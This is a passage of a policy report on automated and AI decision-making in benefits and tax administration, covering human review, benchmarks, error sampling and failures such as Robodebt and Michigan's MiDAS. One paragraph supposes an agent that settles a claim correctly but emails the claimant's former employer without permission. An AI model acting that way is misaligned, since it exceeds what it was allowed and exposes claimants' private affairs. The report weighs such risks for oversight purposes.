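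The workers' use of the tool did not noticeably widen racial or economic gaps, but the same paper cites research in which judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones. A reviewer's average catch rate can hide such a difference, so an agency should measure the rate separately for different groups.

Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied transcripts of caseworkers' meetings in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* and found that workers ignored mid-range scores but paid attention to extreme ones. A fault that raised a family's score from 9 to 11 might therefore change nothing, while one that raised it to 20 could shape the whole discussion.

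People may also know things that an algorithm does not, and they may weigh goals other than accuracy, such as equity. *Better Together?* (2025) reports evidence from a field experiment that human oversight of algorithms can improve both efficiency and equity. One explanation it discusses for disappointing results elsewhere is that agencies have not used algorithms in ways that make the most of these human strengths.

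Software can also help people do the checking. A court issues a default judgment when a defendant never responds to a lawsuit, so nobody points out defects in the claim. *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports an experiment in which 66 law students reviewed such cases. An AI assistant flagged possible defects and quoted the supporting passages from the filings. Students who used it were 5.6% more accurate and 25.9% faster on the average requirement. The quotations probably matter a lot, because they let the reader check a recommendation without searching the file. The students had more time and resources than court staff, so the result may not carry over exactly to a busy court.

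### Why the comparison group matters

Colorado's labour department tested AI on unemployment claims, with a less encouraging result. When a worker and a former employer disagree about why a job ended, an official has to send each of them follow-up questions. Magesh, Martin and colleagues built a system that suggests topics to follow up and drafts the questions, described in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (2026). They used real past claims to compare questions from the system alone, from officials using it, and from officials working unaided. The department's quality reviewers graded the questions.

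The system did not improve quality or speed compared with the unaided officials in the same trial, although it may have made the officials more consistent with one another. The unaided officials probably took more care than usual because they knew they were in an experiment. Many agencies would have bought the system on the evidence that the officials liked it and that its questions were much better than those in the historical files.

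The trial used models that could run inside the department's own secure systems, so its results are weaker evidence of what the strongest commercial models could do, but its lesson about method still holds. The software looks good compared with old files and bad compared with a trial group partly because people do worse under ordinary pressure than in a trial. An agency needs both comparisons, since its staff will still be under that pressure when the trial ends.

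Human officials can make many errors. Magesh and colleagues cite estimates that 44% of SNAP denials are incorrect and that the federal workers' compensation system gets 20% to 40% of its cases wrong. An AI system with a 5% error rate could be a large improvement on offices like these, but would be unacceptable in an office that already does better.

### Benchmarks for public-service work

Running a trial takes time and staff, so agencies often rely on published benchmarks instead. In *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, Rystrøm and colleagues found no benchmark that met all their criteria for public-sector agents. They wanted benchmarks to use realistic public-sector work, include linked tasks in which later steps depend on the results of earlier ones, and report cost and fairness. Only eight papers described benchmarks with linked tasks specific to the public sector, and these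 covered courts, climate finance, logistics and security, not benefits or tax. Of all the papers reviewed, about 78% reported neither cost nor fairness, and only one reported both.

An AI model did most of the screening, and the researchers checked it against 54 papers that they had labelled by hand. They argue that the model's mistakes don't threaten their conclusion because it generally rated papers more generously than they did. That is true for realism and linked tasks, but the model put only 15% of papers in the public-sector category, while the researchers put 24% there, so it may have missed some. There could therefore be a few more benchmarks than the paper suggests, but it's unlikely that many would pass, because fairness results are scarce.

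A benchmark could satisfy all the criteria and still not report how well officials do on the same tasks. Without that figure, an agency can't tell whether 92% accuracy is an improvement.

Some tests come closer to an official's daily work. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) describes a study with a large Canadian child-welfare agency. Language models could help trace how themes in a family's case developed over time, but they could not reliably pick out which case notes were relevant to the family's goals, especially in complex cases. An official who reads only the summary can't easily tell when it leaves out an important note, because it can still read well.

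*Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) uses a simpler test, which covers eligibility for 50 US government benefits. Each benefit appears in two questions, one about a person who qualifies and one about a person who does not. This is a good design because a model that approves everyone would score 50%, and its scores on the two sets of questions would show how it failed. Agencies could copy it at little cost and report wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals separately.

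### Getting the same case right every time

Two people with identical claims should get the same decision, and the software should reach the same decision if it processes one person's claim twice. Most benchmarks do not test this consistency, because they report how often a model is right on a single try.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistently AI models answer simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The Google researchers wrote 136 groups of four closely related questions and put each question to 18 models six times. From the results, they calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly on four tries each, or 16 times in a row.

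| Model | Correct on a single try | Correct 16 times in a row |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The first and last models in the table are less than seven points apart on a single try, but almost 30 points apart on the stricter measure. Refusals to answer explain about four points of Claude Opus 5.5's shortfall.

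On average, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and half from questions that it sometimes got right. An agency could find many of the second kind by running each case twice and comparing the answers, but it would never find the first kind this way, because both runs would give the same wrong answer.

Asking a different company's model to check the answer would help less than it might seem, because models from different companies tended to fail on the same version of a question. In one group of four versions of a spatial reasoning question, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, and models rarely failed the other three. Within a single model, failing one version only weakly predicted failing the others. A system that reads one pension letter correctly may therefore misread another with a slightly different layout.

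Models were nearly perfect on the mathematical questions and weakest on images, while people showed the opposite pattern. Errors in visual perception caused about 73% of the models' wrong answers. Reading text in images was among the hardest tasks for the models and among the easiest for people. If an agency can pay for only a little human checking, this is a reason to use it on photographed documents like Hale's pension letter rather than on arithmetic.

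Extra computing time would not solve the problem with images. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned more before answering, its score on the strict measure rose from 55% to 97.5% on mathematical questions but only from 67% to 70% on images.

These failure rates are too high to use as estimates for ordinary casework, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong. The test is better evidence of where models fail, and how unevenly. The researchers also kept only groups of questions in which at least three out of four people had solved the first one. Even with that advantage, individual people got 9% of those first questions wrong, and all four were right on just 86 of the 136. Officials in benefits offices have long been inconsistent with one another too.

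### Long tasks and rare errors

An agent that handles a whole claim has to open the letters, find the right records, work out the income, apply the rules and send the result. Suppose this takes 20 steps and each one succeeds 99% of the time. If the failures are independent, the agent will complete about 82% of claims without a failure (0.99²⁰). To raise that to 99%, it would need to get each step right about 99.95% of the time.

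Failures may not be independent, since a badly scanned file can cause several steps to fail. If failures cluster in the same few claims, more claims get through every step without one. However they are distributed, the success rate can't fall below 80%, so 82% is close to the worst possible result for steps of this quality.

The calculation also assumes that a failed step ruins the claim, but agents can often notice a problem and try again. If the agent repaired nine out of ten failed steps, the success rate would rise to about 98%. The chance of finishing a long task therefore depends heavily on whether the agent can recognise its own mistakes.

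Showing that errors are rare takes many cases. Suppose an agency wants evidence that its system makes fewer than 1 error in 1,000 decisions. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* randomly chosen cases would be 0.999ⁿ, which falls below 5% at 2,995 cases. About 3,000 cases without an error would therefore support the claim with 95% confidence. In general, the number of error-free cases needed for 95% confidence is about three divided by the error rate the agency wants to rule out.

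One error in the sample raises the requirement to about 4,700 cases, and two raise it to about 6,300. A good system can also fail the test. Software with a true error rate of 1 in 10,000 has about a one-in-four chance of making at least one error in 3,000 cases.

If an official needs 20 minutes to check a case properly, checking 3,000 cases takes 1,000 hours, or roughly half a year's work for one person. An agency that handles a million claims a year could easily justify that. Making sure the result isn't misleading is harder.

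The agency has to know the right answer to each test case. Kelly and colleagues removed 115 of 251 groups of elementary questions after an audit found problems such as ambiguous wording, wrong reference answers or variants that had changed the task. Benefits claims are much messier than elementary questions. If the officials who prepare the answers are wrong once in every 100 cases, the test cannot reliably detect an error rate of 1 in 1,000.

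Repeated attempts at the same cases do not count as new cases. Each model in *Humanity's First Exam* gave 3,264 answers, but to only 544 questions. A good overall result may also be weak evidence about a small group. If 2% of claimants receive a foreign pension, a random sample of 3,000 would contain about 60 of them. If the system made no errors in those 60 cases, the agency could conclude only that the error rate for that group is probably below 5%. The agency could deliberately include more of these claims in the test. It would also have to repeat the test after any update that might change the system's decisions.

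Accuracy also does not measure what else an agent does while reaching its answer. An agent could settle a claim correctly but email the claimant's former employer without permission, and the benchmark would record a success. Google's test could not have found this kind of behaviour because it gave the models no tools. A wrong answer also does not always mean that a model could not do the work. Kelly and colleagues found 42 failures in which a model, usually one of the smaller ones, worked out the correct result and then gave a different final answer. Agencies therefore need to examine an agent's actions and working as well as its results.

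### Passing uncertain cases to a person

An agency can let an AI system decide the cases where its confidence is high and send the rest to officials. The share of cases the system decides alone is called its coverage. Lowering coverage usually reduces unsupervised errors, because the difficult cases go to officials, but it also gives them more work.

In this invented example, the system from the start of this section handles 100,000 claims and would get 2,000 of them wrong on its own. Its errors are concentrated in low-confidence cases. The officials again catch half of the errors they see and wrongly change 1% of the correct results.

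| Claims settled without a person | Error rate among those claims | Total errors after officials review the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.0% | 2,000 |
| 90,000 | 1.0% | 1,539 |
| 70,000 | 0.3% | 1,387 |
| 50,000 | 0.2% | 1,531 |
| 0 | – | 1,980 |

Sending 30,000 claims to officials gives the best result of the five levels of coverage, with 30% fewer errors than full review and less than a third of the work. When officials review more than that, they spend more of their time on claims that were already right, and they add more mistakes than they catch. Reviewing every claim is therefore not necessarily safest, though the best level of coverage would differ for another system or group of officials.

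All of this depends on the system being less confident when it is wrong. If its confidence were unrelated to its errors, the claims it was least sure of would have the same 2% error rate as the rest, and referring them would achieve almost nothing. *Humanity's First Exam* reports that Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of the failures examined, compared with 14% for Google's models and 7% for OpenAI's. An AI judge produced these figures, and a second one put Anthropic's at 26%, but both found that most wrong answers showed no visible doubt. The researchers did not measure how often the models hedged when they were right, so hedging may not be a useful sign of error.

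An agency may get better results from a model's confidence score than from the wording of its answer. It can also send cases to a person for reasons unrelated to the model's confidence, such as conflicting records or a missing document. *Learning When Not to Decide* (2026) uses the term "factual presumptuousness" for deciding without enough facts. In many benefits cases, the sensible response is to ask the claimant for the missing fact, which an official would have to do anyway.

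Referred cases may also be harder for people. In the food-stamp trial, unaided caseworkers got only 22% of the hardest questions right, about the same as guessing. If officials do as badly on referred cases, the 50% catch rate in the example is too high, and the agency would need specialists to handle those cases.

Referral does not catch mistakes that the system makes with high confidence. If the software reads "£200 every four weeks" as a quarterly payment and nothing else in the file contradicts it, no official opens Hale's claim. The agency can find such errors only by also sending officials a random sample of high-confidence claims, with the original letters attached.

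## Administrative decisions already made without an official

Some governments have let software decide cases on its own for decades. In 2019, 13 Swedish agencies made about 148 million decisions about people and companies, and software made 121 million of them without a caseworker looking at them. Riksrevisionen, Sweden's national audit office, collected these figures for *Automatiserat beslutsfattande i statsförvaltningen* (2020). The agencies' automation followed fixed rules and used no AI. The oldest of their 112 automated processes date from the 1970s.

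The auditors looked closely at three services.

| Service | Decisions in 2019 | Fully automatic | What sends a case to an official |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income tax | 6.7 million | 89.7% of returns | Adding-up errors, missing figures, written remarks, selection for a risk check |
| Parental benefit | 3.3 million | 56% | Unclear insurance status, both parents claiming the same days, any refusal |
| Learner's driving permits | 353,000 | 56% | Entries in police registers, some medical diagnoses, unreadable paper forms |

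### How a case leaves the automatic path

The three services work in much the same way. A person applies online, or on paper that the agency scans, and software runs programmed checks. If the case passes them all, the software issues a decision. If it fails one, a caseworker either decides the case or fixes the problem and returns it to the system, which reruns the checks and can then issue the decision. An official has seen these returned cases, so they are not unsupervised even though a computer makes the final decision. This is one reason to separate the 121 million fully automatic decisions from the 137 million that passed through automated processes.

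The largest processes tend to be the most automated. The average process was 69% automatic, but software settled 88% of all cases. The agencies mostly cited complicated rules as the reason they had not automated more. Several also mentioned old IT systems or too few cases to justify the cost.

### Parental benefit and driving permits in Sweden

Sweden's Social Insurance Agency automated parental benefit in January 2014. The software checks whether Swedish social insurance covers the parent, what the parent earns, whether the parent can claim for that child, and whether another benefit already pays for the same days. It cannot refuse a claim, even in part. A caseworker decides every claim that the software cannot grant.

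The share of claims decided automatically doubled from 28% in 2014 to 56% in 2019. Fully automatic decisions took 3.1 days on average in 2019, compared with 8.3 days for all claims. This comparison overstates the benefit of automation because the software handles the easy claims, but the share of all parents who got an answer within 30 days also rose, from 88% in the year before automation to 94% in the first year after it.

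The evidence on accuracy is weaker. In 2016 the agency checked 1,000 randomly chosen cases and found errors in 10% of them, affecting 2% of the days it had paid for. The main known risk was parents claiming for days when they were at work. The errors, some of them deliberate, came from what parents had reported, and the agency has found no programming faults. A caseworker who read only the application would probably have missed many of them. Even so, 90% of cases correct is well below the 97% target that *The Agentic State* proposes for benefit claims decided by agents. The sample covered the whole benefit, so it doesn't show whether the automatic cases were more or less accurate than the others.

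The agency had planned since 2014 to add more manual checks, but by October 2020 it had no permanent random or risk-based ones. A year earlier it had started checking 10,000 random cases, but it had not finished. After June 2020 it also dropped automatic decisions from its internal payment checks to concentrate on mistakes in manual work. The targeted checks meant as a replacement had not begun. The agency nevertheless rated the automatic process as good in its yearly quality analysis, although the reviews behind that analysis left out automatic decisions.

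Automated decisions on learner's permits have a better record, as far as anyone has checked. The applicant supplies a health declaration and an eyesight certificate, and the software checks the road traffic register and police records of crimes and suspected crimes. If there is any discrepancy, the case goes to an official. A simple application that the software can approve gets a decision on the day the last document arrives.

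The Transport Agency sampled its fully automatic permit decisions until 2018 and says it never found an error. The strength of that evidence depends on how many cases it sampled. Finding no errors in 300 cases, for example, would only rule out an error rate above about 1%, which could still mean nearly 2,000 wrong permits among the roughly 198,000 that software decided in 2019. When the agency has investigated wrong permits, the cause has usually been manual handling. Riksrevisionen suggested that the agency consider automating more.

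The Transport Agency would find it hard to return to manual processing. In spring 2019 its IT system slowed down, more cases had to be handled manually, and long queues built up. The department told the auditors that it does not have enough caseworkers to handle the full volume by hand. The continued use of an automated service is therefore weak evidence of its quality, because an agency that has lost its caseworkers may have no practical alternative.

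### Income tax in Sweden and Germany

Sweden's Tax Agency fills in much of the tax return before the taxpayer sees it, using figures from employers, banks and other lenders. These figures tend to be more accurate than what taxpayers report themselves. The online form blocks a return that has missing figures or doesn't add up. Paper returns contain roughly five times as many such errors as online returns.

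Fixed-rule software works out the final tax. When a return reaches an official, the reason is often mundane, such as a remark in the box for other information. In 2019, handling these remarks and formal errors took the equivalent of 340 full-time jobs at the agency. The agency also picks out some returns that look risky, for instance because of the deductions they claim.

Riksrevisionen criticised this part most. The Tax Agency did too few manual checks given the number of deductions and the share that were wrong, officials skipped some of the checks the system assigned to them, and nobody regularly followed up the results. The agency uses a random sample to estimate how much tax it fails to assess correctly. But the sample leaves out returns that taxpayers approved without changes, so it misses cases where an employer reports the wrong salary and the taxpayer approves it.

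German tax offices automate much less, settling 16.7% of income-tax assessments automatically in 2024, up from 12.9% in 2022, according to the federal government's answer to a parliamentary question (Deutscher Bundestag, *Entwicklungen beim Steuervollzug 2024*, 2025). The two countries have similar rates of online filing (81.1% of German income-tax returns in 2024 and 83% of Swedish returns in 2019), so this does not explain the gap. Sweden's use of figures from employers and banks may explain it better, as may differences in tax law and in how cautiously each country selects returns for checking.

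Tax offices in the German state of Baden-Württemberg handled 4.69 million income-tax cases in 2024 and settled 15.93% of them, or about 747,000, automatically (Finanzministerium Baden-Württemberg, *Leistungsbilanz 2024*, 2025). The average case took 50 days, down from 63 the year before, but full automation can explain only a small part of that improvement. The automatic share grew by three percentage points, so even if those extra returns had taken no time, the average would have fallen by only about two days.

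### Benefits worked out from old income figures

The software in another Swedish service worked as designed and had a good register available, but thousands of people still got too little money.

Sick pay and parental benefit depend on an estimate of what a person will earn in a year, called SGI. The Social Insurance Agency sets this figure again each time somebody claims, which comes to about 9 million decisions a year. Riksrevisionen's *Fastställande av SGI* (2026) describes three routes:

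- In about 7.5 million cases, software reuses the figure from an earlier decision after only a few checks.
- In about 260,000 cases, the claimant reports new earnings, and software accepts them after a comparison with the pay that employers report to the Tax Agency each month.
- In about 1.25 million cases, a caseworker decides.

Both automatic routes apply fixed rules. To test the results, the auditors recalculated people's yearly income from records of their pay and working conditions at the time. They counted the agency's figure as a match if it was within 5% of theirs. Where the claimant had reported new earnings, about four in five figures matched, and the rest were too high about as often as too low.

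Reused figures became less accurate as they aged. Where the last figure was at least three years old, the auditors put the systematic deviation at almost 40%, and a clear majority of the figures were too low. They estimate that old figures lead the agency to make about 40,000 decisions a year that are too low, mostly by 5% to 20%. For example, a parent who earned 360,000 kronor a year when the agency last set the figure may now earn 400,000. If the parent confirms the old amount, the figure will be 10% too low, and the agency will set the benefit too low as a result.

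Those 40,000 decisions are only about 0.5% of the 7.5 million. That share understates the risk for people on ordinary pay, because the auditors left out anyone whose income figure reached the benefit's ceiling, where an old figure would make no difference. It also doesn't show how concentrated the errors are among people with old figures, so an agency that tracked only its average error rate could easily miss the problem.

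The mistake usually starts when a claimant confirms that the old details still apply. The software then relies on that answer and makes a new assessment only if the last decision is more than five years old. The agency has had digital access to monthly pay data since 2021 but uses it mainly on the other two routes. A large gap between recent pay and the old figure would be a good reason to ask the claimant. It would not always indicate a mistake, since someone on parental leave has little recent pay and may have a legal right to keep a higher figure.

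For years nobody at the agency noticed how unreliable the old figures were. In April 2025 its internal auditors found no traceable risk assessment or check of income details for the 7.5 million reused figures. The closest was a yearly check that had ended in 2014. Riksrevisionen also found that the agency had not made clear which department was responsible for SGI as a whole.

Caseworkers were not obviously more reliable on the difficult cases that reached them. The agency reviewed 300 cases in which unemployed people might have had the right to keep an earlier income figure, and found that caseworkers had applied the rules wrongly in 39%. These were hard cases, so the error rate can't be compared directly with the software's. In May 2024 the agency added a warning for incomes that look implausibly high for the hours worked, but caseworkers often missed it. The auditors calculated that the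 agency could have settled at least 35,000 more cases a year automatically without reducing accuracy.

A German pilot could also lead people to confirm details they haven't checked. The tax office in Kassel now prepares income-tax returns for some citizens, a service that Hessisches Ministerium der Finanzen's *Pressekonferenz zum OFD-Jahresbericht 2025* (2026) calls unique in Germany. This saves people a tedious job, but taxpayers who no longer fill in the form may be less likely to notice a missing deduction, and the office can't include expenses it doesn't know about.

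### Choosing which cases a person reads

An unsupervised service depends heavily on the filter that picks cases for officials. In Germany, software checks each tax return for signs that the state might lose revenue and gives officials notes on what to examine. If it finds nothing worth checking, the office can issue the assessment automatically, according to Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz's *Einteilung von Einkommensteuerfällen in Risikoklassen als Bestandteil des Risikomanagements* (2021). Offices also send officials some returns at random, which the tax authority uses for quality control and to discourage cheating, according to the same auditors' *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuerveranlagung* (2020). Sweden's parental benefit had no permanent check of this kind.

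The filter seems to help. In Baden-Württemberg, the software could check rental income from up to seven properties per taxpayer, and officials had to handle cases with more properties without it. Auditors compared the two groups, found clearly more errors in the cases handled without the software, and concluded that the software basically works (Rechnungshof Baden-Württemberg, 2020). But people with eight or more properties also have more complicated returns, so some of those extra errors would probably have occurred anyway.

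Other German auditors have been less satisfied. The Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz objected to a separate system of risk classes because tax offices had no clear rules for assigning them and could treat similar taxpayers differently. Officials also had to review the whole case to choose a class, which used up the time the filter was meant to save. In Bavaria, auditors found in 2022 that the filter still had defects more than ten years after its introduction, and they recommended better data. The state parliament asked the government to act that May, and the auditors were still following the matter in 2025 (Bayerischer Oberster Rechnungshof, *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuer*, 2025).

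Statistical models can also select people for investigation. Sweden's Social Insurance Agency has used one to score people who claim temporary parental benefit, which pays parents who stay home from work to look after a child. The scores are meant to predict who might be cheating, and a high score can lead to an investigation. According to Lighthouse Reports (2024), an investigative newsroom, the agency has scored hundreds of thousands of people with such algorithms and said very little about it.

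According to Lighthouse Reports, the agency's official supervisor concluded in 2018 that the model for this benefit "in its current design does not pass for equal treatment". The agency rejected that conclusion and questioned the analysis. Two years later, Riksrevisionen described the checks on temporary parental benefit as more developed than those on ordinary parental benefit because they included random samples and risk profiles. Both assessments have merit. A service needs some way of finding bad claims, but a model that sends certain groups to investigators more often can treat people unfairly even if officials make every final decision. Random checks avoid that problem, though they find fewer errors for the same amount of work.

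### Do refusals need a person?

Sweden takes a cautious approach to parental benefit, approving claims automatically but sending any that might be refused to a caseworker. Canada's immigration department is more cautious still, with an officer making the final decision on approvals as well as refusals.

If caseworkers review only refusals, they miss claims that are granted but underpaid. A Swedish parent whose benefit is based on an old, lower income loses money, but no caseworker opens the file because the claim was granted. To catch such errors, the agency would also need to check awards that look low compared with current pay.

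Swedish income tax is the best evidence that unfavourable decisions can also be made without human supervision. Software settles about nine in ten returns, and a final tax decision can leave a person owing money, so software almost certainly issues many of those bills. Some other Swedish processes are fully automatic, so any refusals in them are also made by software. Automation may work for income tax because taxpayers have already seen the figures and had a chance to correct them, so a bill that matches what they approved does not surprise them as a rejection might.

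This is limited evidence about automated refusals in general. The benefits agency did not let its software refuse parents, so its experience can't show how well the software would have made those decisions. Automated refusals would be easier to defend when they depend on a simple fact the applicant can check, such as an age limit, than when they depend on how the applicant's job is classified.

Fixed rules are the most consistent feature of the services that have lasted. Good registers matter too, but only if the software checks them for the fact that decides the case. The Social Insurance Agency, for example, had access to recent pay data but relied on what claimants had said years earlier.

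Officials also need a way to find mistakes afterwards. In Riksrevisionen's survey, 12 of the 13 agencies had found wrong automatic decisions. Most had found some through their own follow-up, but almost as many had learned of errors from the public or from caseworkers. The most common cause was an honest mistake by the applicant.

Complaints are an unreliable way to find the remaining errors. If a Swedish claimant asks the Social Insurance Agency to reconsider a decision, an official reviews it, and sometimes the agency only then learns that the person's income has changed. But someone whose payment is 10% too low may never suspect a mistake. Research cited by the auditors found that only about 20% of Swedes knew that public bodies make automated decisions. Six of the 13 agencies did not tell people when a decision was automated.

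### Are AI agents issuing binding decisions?

None of these audits describes an AI agent that issues binding decisions without prior human approval, but they don't rule out that some government allows one in 2026. Riksrevisionen's finding that Swedish agencies used no AI for automated decisions is from 2019, before language models could work as capable agents, and the other audits cover only a few services in two countries. Canada and Britain let AI decide some cases alone, and most governments had no open register of their algorithms when the OECD last asked, so an agency could be running such a system legally and with little publicity.

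The nearest documented cases stop short of a binding decision or leave the agent's authority unclear:

- The German state of Hesse runs MAXi, a virtual assistant with AI support, on its own tax cloud, so that staff can use it for actual tax cases. It has also tested Le Chat, a general assistant similar to ChatGPT, with several hundred licences across the finance ministry's offices. Being able to use an assistant on a case does not give it the power to issue an assessment.
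- Germany's federal digital ministry has set up a framework for piloting agents in public bodies, described in BMDS's *Ergebnisbericht Agentic AI Hub*. An agent in a pilot might only collect documents, so the existence of a pilot says little about who decides.
- Social security institutions in France and Italy were still testing and piloting AI, according to OECD's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence in Social Security*. They were also still working out basics such as access to data and who should be in charge.
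- Estonia's Bürokratt answers citizens' questions, and its new language model is for the same job.

Even with better registers, the first binding decision by an AI agent could be hard to identify. An official list would probably describe Rosa Hale's claim as fixed-rule automation, because the last program in the chain applies a written formula. But if nobody checks the pension amount, the language model that read the letter has determined the only uncertain fact in the claim. A useful register would have to name the systems that supply the facts as well as the one that issues the decision.

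## What inquiries found when automated decisions went wrong

Auditors found errors in Sweden's automated services, but none of those services collapsed. Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands each had to abandon a decision-making method after it harmed thousands of people, and the inquiries and lawsuits that followed left detailed records. The Australian and Michigan systems applied fixed rules, and the Dutch one was a statistical model that picked claims for officials to check, so none of the three cases involved modern AI.

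### Robodebt's averaging error

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that Australia's government ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover supposed social security overpayments. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry that could compel witnesses to give evidence, describes how the scheme worked in an overview reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

The department compared the income people had declared while on benefit with the yearly earnings their employers had reported to the tax office. If the two didn't match, it told the person to go online and explain. If the person didn't reply, or just confirmed the employer's figure, the system spread the earnings evenly over the period the employer had given. It then raised a debt for any fortnight in which this average was too high for the benefit paid.

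Suppose a person earns A$12,000 in ten fortnights of work and claims benefit in the other sixteen, correctly declaring no income. The person owes nothing, but averaging the income over the year assigns A$12,000 ÷ 26 = A$461.54 to every fortnight. In a simplified version of the rules, the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$150 a fortnight. The software would therefore find an overpayment of 0.5 × (461.54 − 150) = A$155.77 in each of the sixteen fortnights, or A$2,492 in total. A 10% penalty, which the scheme often added, would bring the bill to A$2,741.

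The tax office's figure in this example is correct, but it is an annual total, and the benefit depends on what someone earned in each fortnight. Averaging would give the right debt for a person who had earned A$461.54 every fortnight and hidden it. The software could not distinguish that person from the honest one. It would have avoided this particular mistake if the employer had listed the ten fortnights of work, but employers only had to report the financial year.

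Before Robodebt, the department had compared these records for years without relying on them in this way. Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those most likely to contain a large overpayment. They read each file, contacted the person and, if that didn't settle the matter, required the employer to supply details. From September 2016, the new system sent 20,000 letters a week.

### Who had to prove what

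Robodebt made current and former claimants disprove debts that the department had not established. Some had to account for earnings from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed, and others would not help. The department deliberately left the compliance team's telephone number off its letters so that people would reply online. The debt notices did not explain how the debts were calculated.

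People who did reply could still get a false debt. The first letter asked them to confirm their employer and earnings, and many did so because the yearly total was right. The website did not warn them that the system would then average that total. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, or 76% of those who had used the online system.

Officials could have expected many Robodebt debts to be wrong. In trials in 2015, only about 40% of people contacted the department. The royal commission concluded from those results that about 60% of the planned reviews would produce debts that were probably wrong, according to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. The department went ahead without properly evaluating the trials.

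According to the same extracts, a staff whistleblower warned in January 2017 that officers were not allowed to check the system's results against evidence the person or employer had already supplied. A payslip that disproved a debt could therefore have been in the department's own files. A better program might have found the payslip, but only if managers had let the program use that evidence.

### Five years of warnings

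The earliest warning came in late 2014, before the scheme began. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 did not mention averaging and stated that the way officials assessed income would not change.

In January 2017, after weeks of news reports about false debts, the department running the scheme paused the online system. The system restarted after the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, found in April that it met legal and policy requirements. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes both events in its report on the investigation of six people referred by the Royal Commission.

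The anti-corruption investigators found that two of the six officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled officers of the other department while they were preparing the proposal for Cabinet in 2015. The other had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The investigators decided they did not have enough admissible evidence to refer either of them for prosecution. They cleared the remaining four officials of corrupt conduct.

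For more than two years after the restart, ministers and officials cited the Ombudsman's report as proof that the scheme was lawful. The report had failed as a safeguard, and their use of it made the scheme harder for anyone else to stop.

Appeals corrected individual debts but did not change the method of calculating them. By 30 May 2017, a tribunal had rejected income averaging in about 29 decisions, according to the Federal Court of Australia. The department could have appealed to get a ruling that settled the point, but it applied each decision only to the case concerned and kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so a claimant was unlikely to know that others had already won. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme later recommended publishing important decisions and asked the government to consider giving a body the power to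 audit automated decisions.

In August 2018, an outside law firm advised in a draft that averaging was not permissible, but nobody had the advice completed or acted on it. The Solicitor-General, the government's most senior legal adviser, reached the same conclusion in September 2019. Two months later, the government announced that it would stop raising debts on averaging alone. By then, two people had challenged their debts in the Federal Court.

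The Australian government had unlawfully demanded at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). The government promised to refund the money and withdraw the debts, and paid A$112 million to settle a class action.

These figures don't show how many of the 433,000 owed nothing, because a debt based only on averaging had no legal basis even if the person had been overpaid. About 202,000 other members of the class action had debts that the department had worked out from payslips, bank statements and similar evidence, so the comparison with tax records did find some real overpayments. Officers using the older method could have pursued those overpayments without inventing income for other people.

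### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS in October 2013. Bridge Michigan reports that the system was designed to find fraud without human oversight. For nearly two years, it could accuse people of fraud, decide they were guilty and start collecting money from them.

In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court summarised the claimants' account of how the software worked. The software looked for differences between what a claimant and an employer had reported, then sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, often to an online account that the person no longer used, and allowed ten days for a reply. If the person didn't reply, or ticked certain answers, the software found fraud. The penalty could be four times the disputed benefit.

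The claimants also said that the software spread a person's earnings over a whole quarter, so someone who worked in January, lost the job and truthfully reported no income in March could look dishonest. Robodebt made much the same mistake. Michigan's system also produced findings about claimants' intentions, which earnings records cannot establish. People misreport income by accident, and an unanswered questionnaire does not show that they meant to deceive.

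The system flagged 53,633 cases of fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015, and a state review of some of them found that 93% were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). That review covered 22,427 cases that the software had decided alone. The engineer and writer Robert Charette gave the results of a later, larger review in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018:

| How the agency found fraud | Cases reviewed | Share that were wrong |
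|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

Staff may have caught some of the software's mistakes, but the gap between 85% and 44% does not measure how much staff helped, because the two groups probably contained different kinds of cases. Even 44% is a terrible error rate for accusations of fraud. A rule requiring a person to take part would have left roughly 10,000 of these false findings in place.

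The 85% refers only to cases in which the software found fraud, not to all the claims it processed. If it had handled a million claims, for example, and made no other mistakes, its 34,000 false accusations would amount to 3.4% of claims. Its overall accuracy would be 96.6%, just short of the 97% target in *The Agentic State*. An agency that reported only overall accuracy could therefore hide a high error rate in its adverse decisions.

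Some people accused of unemployment fraud lost tax refunds or had to pay "without the opportunity to present exculpatory evidence or otherwise be heard", according to the court order quoted in Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023). A right to appeal did little to help people who first learned of the accusation when the state took their money.

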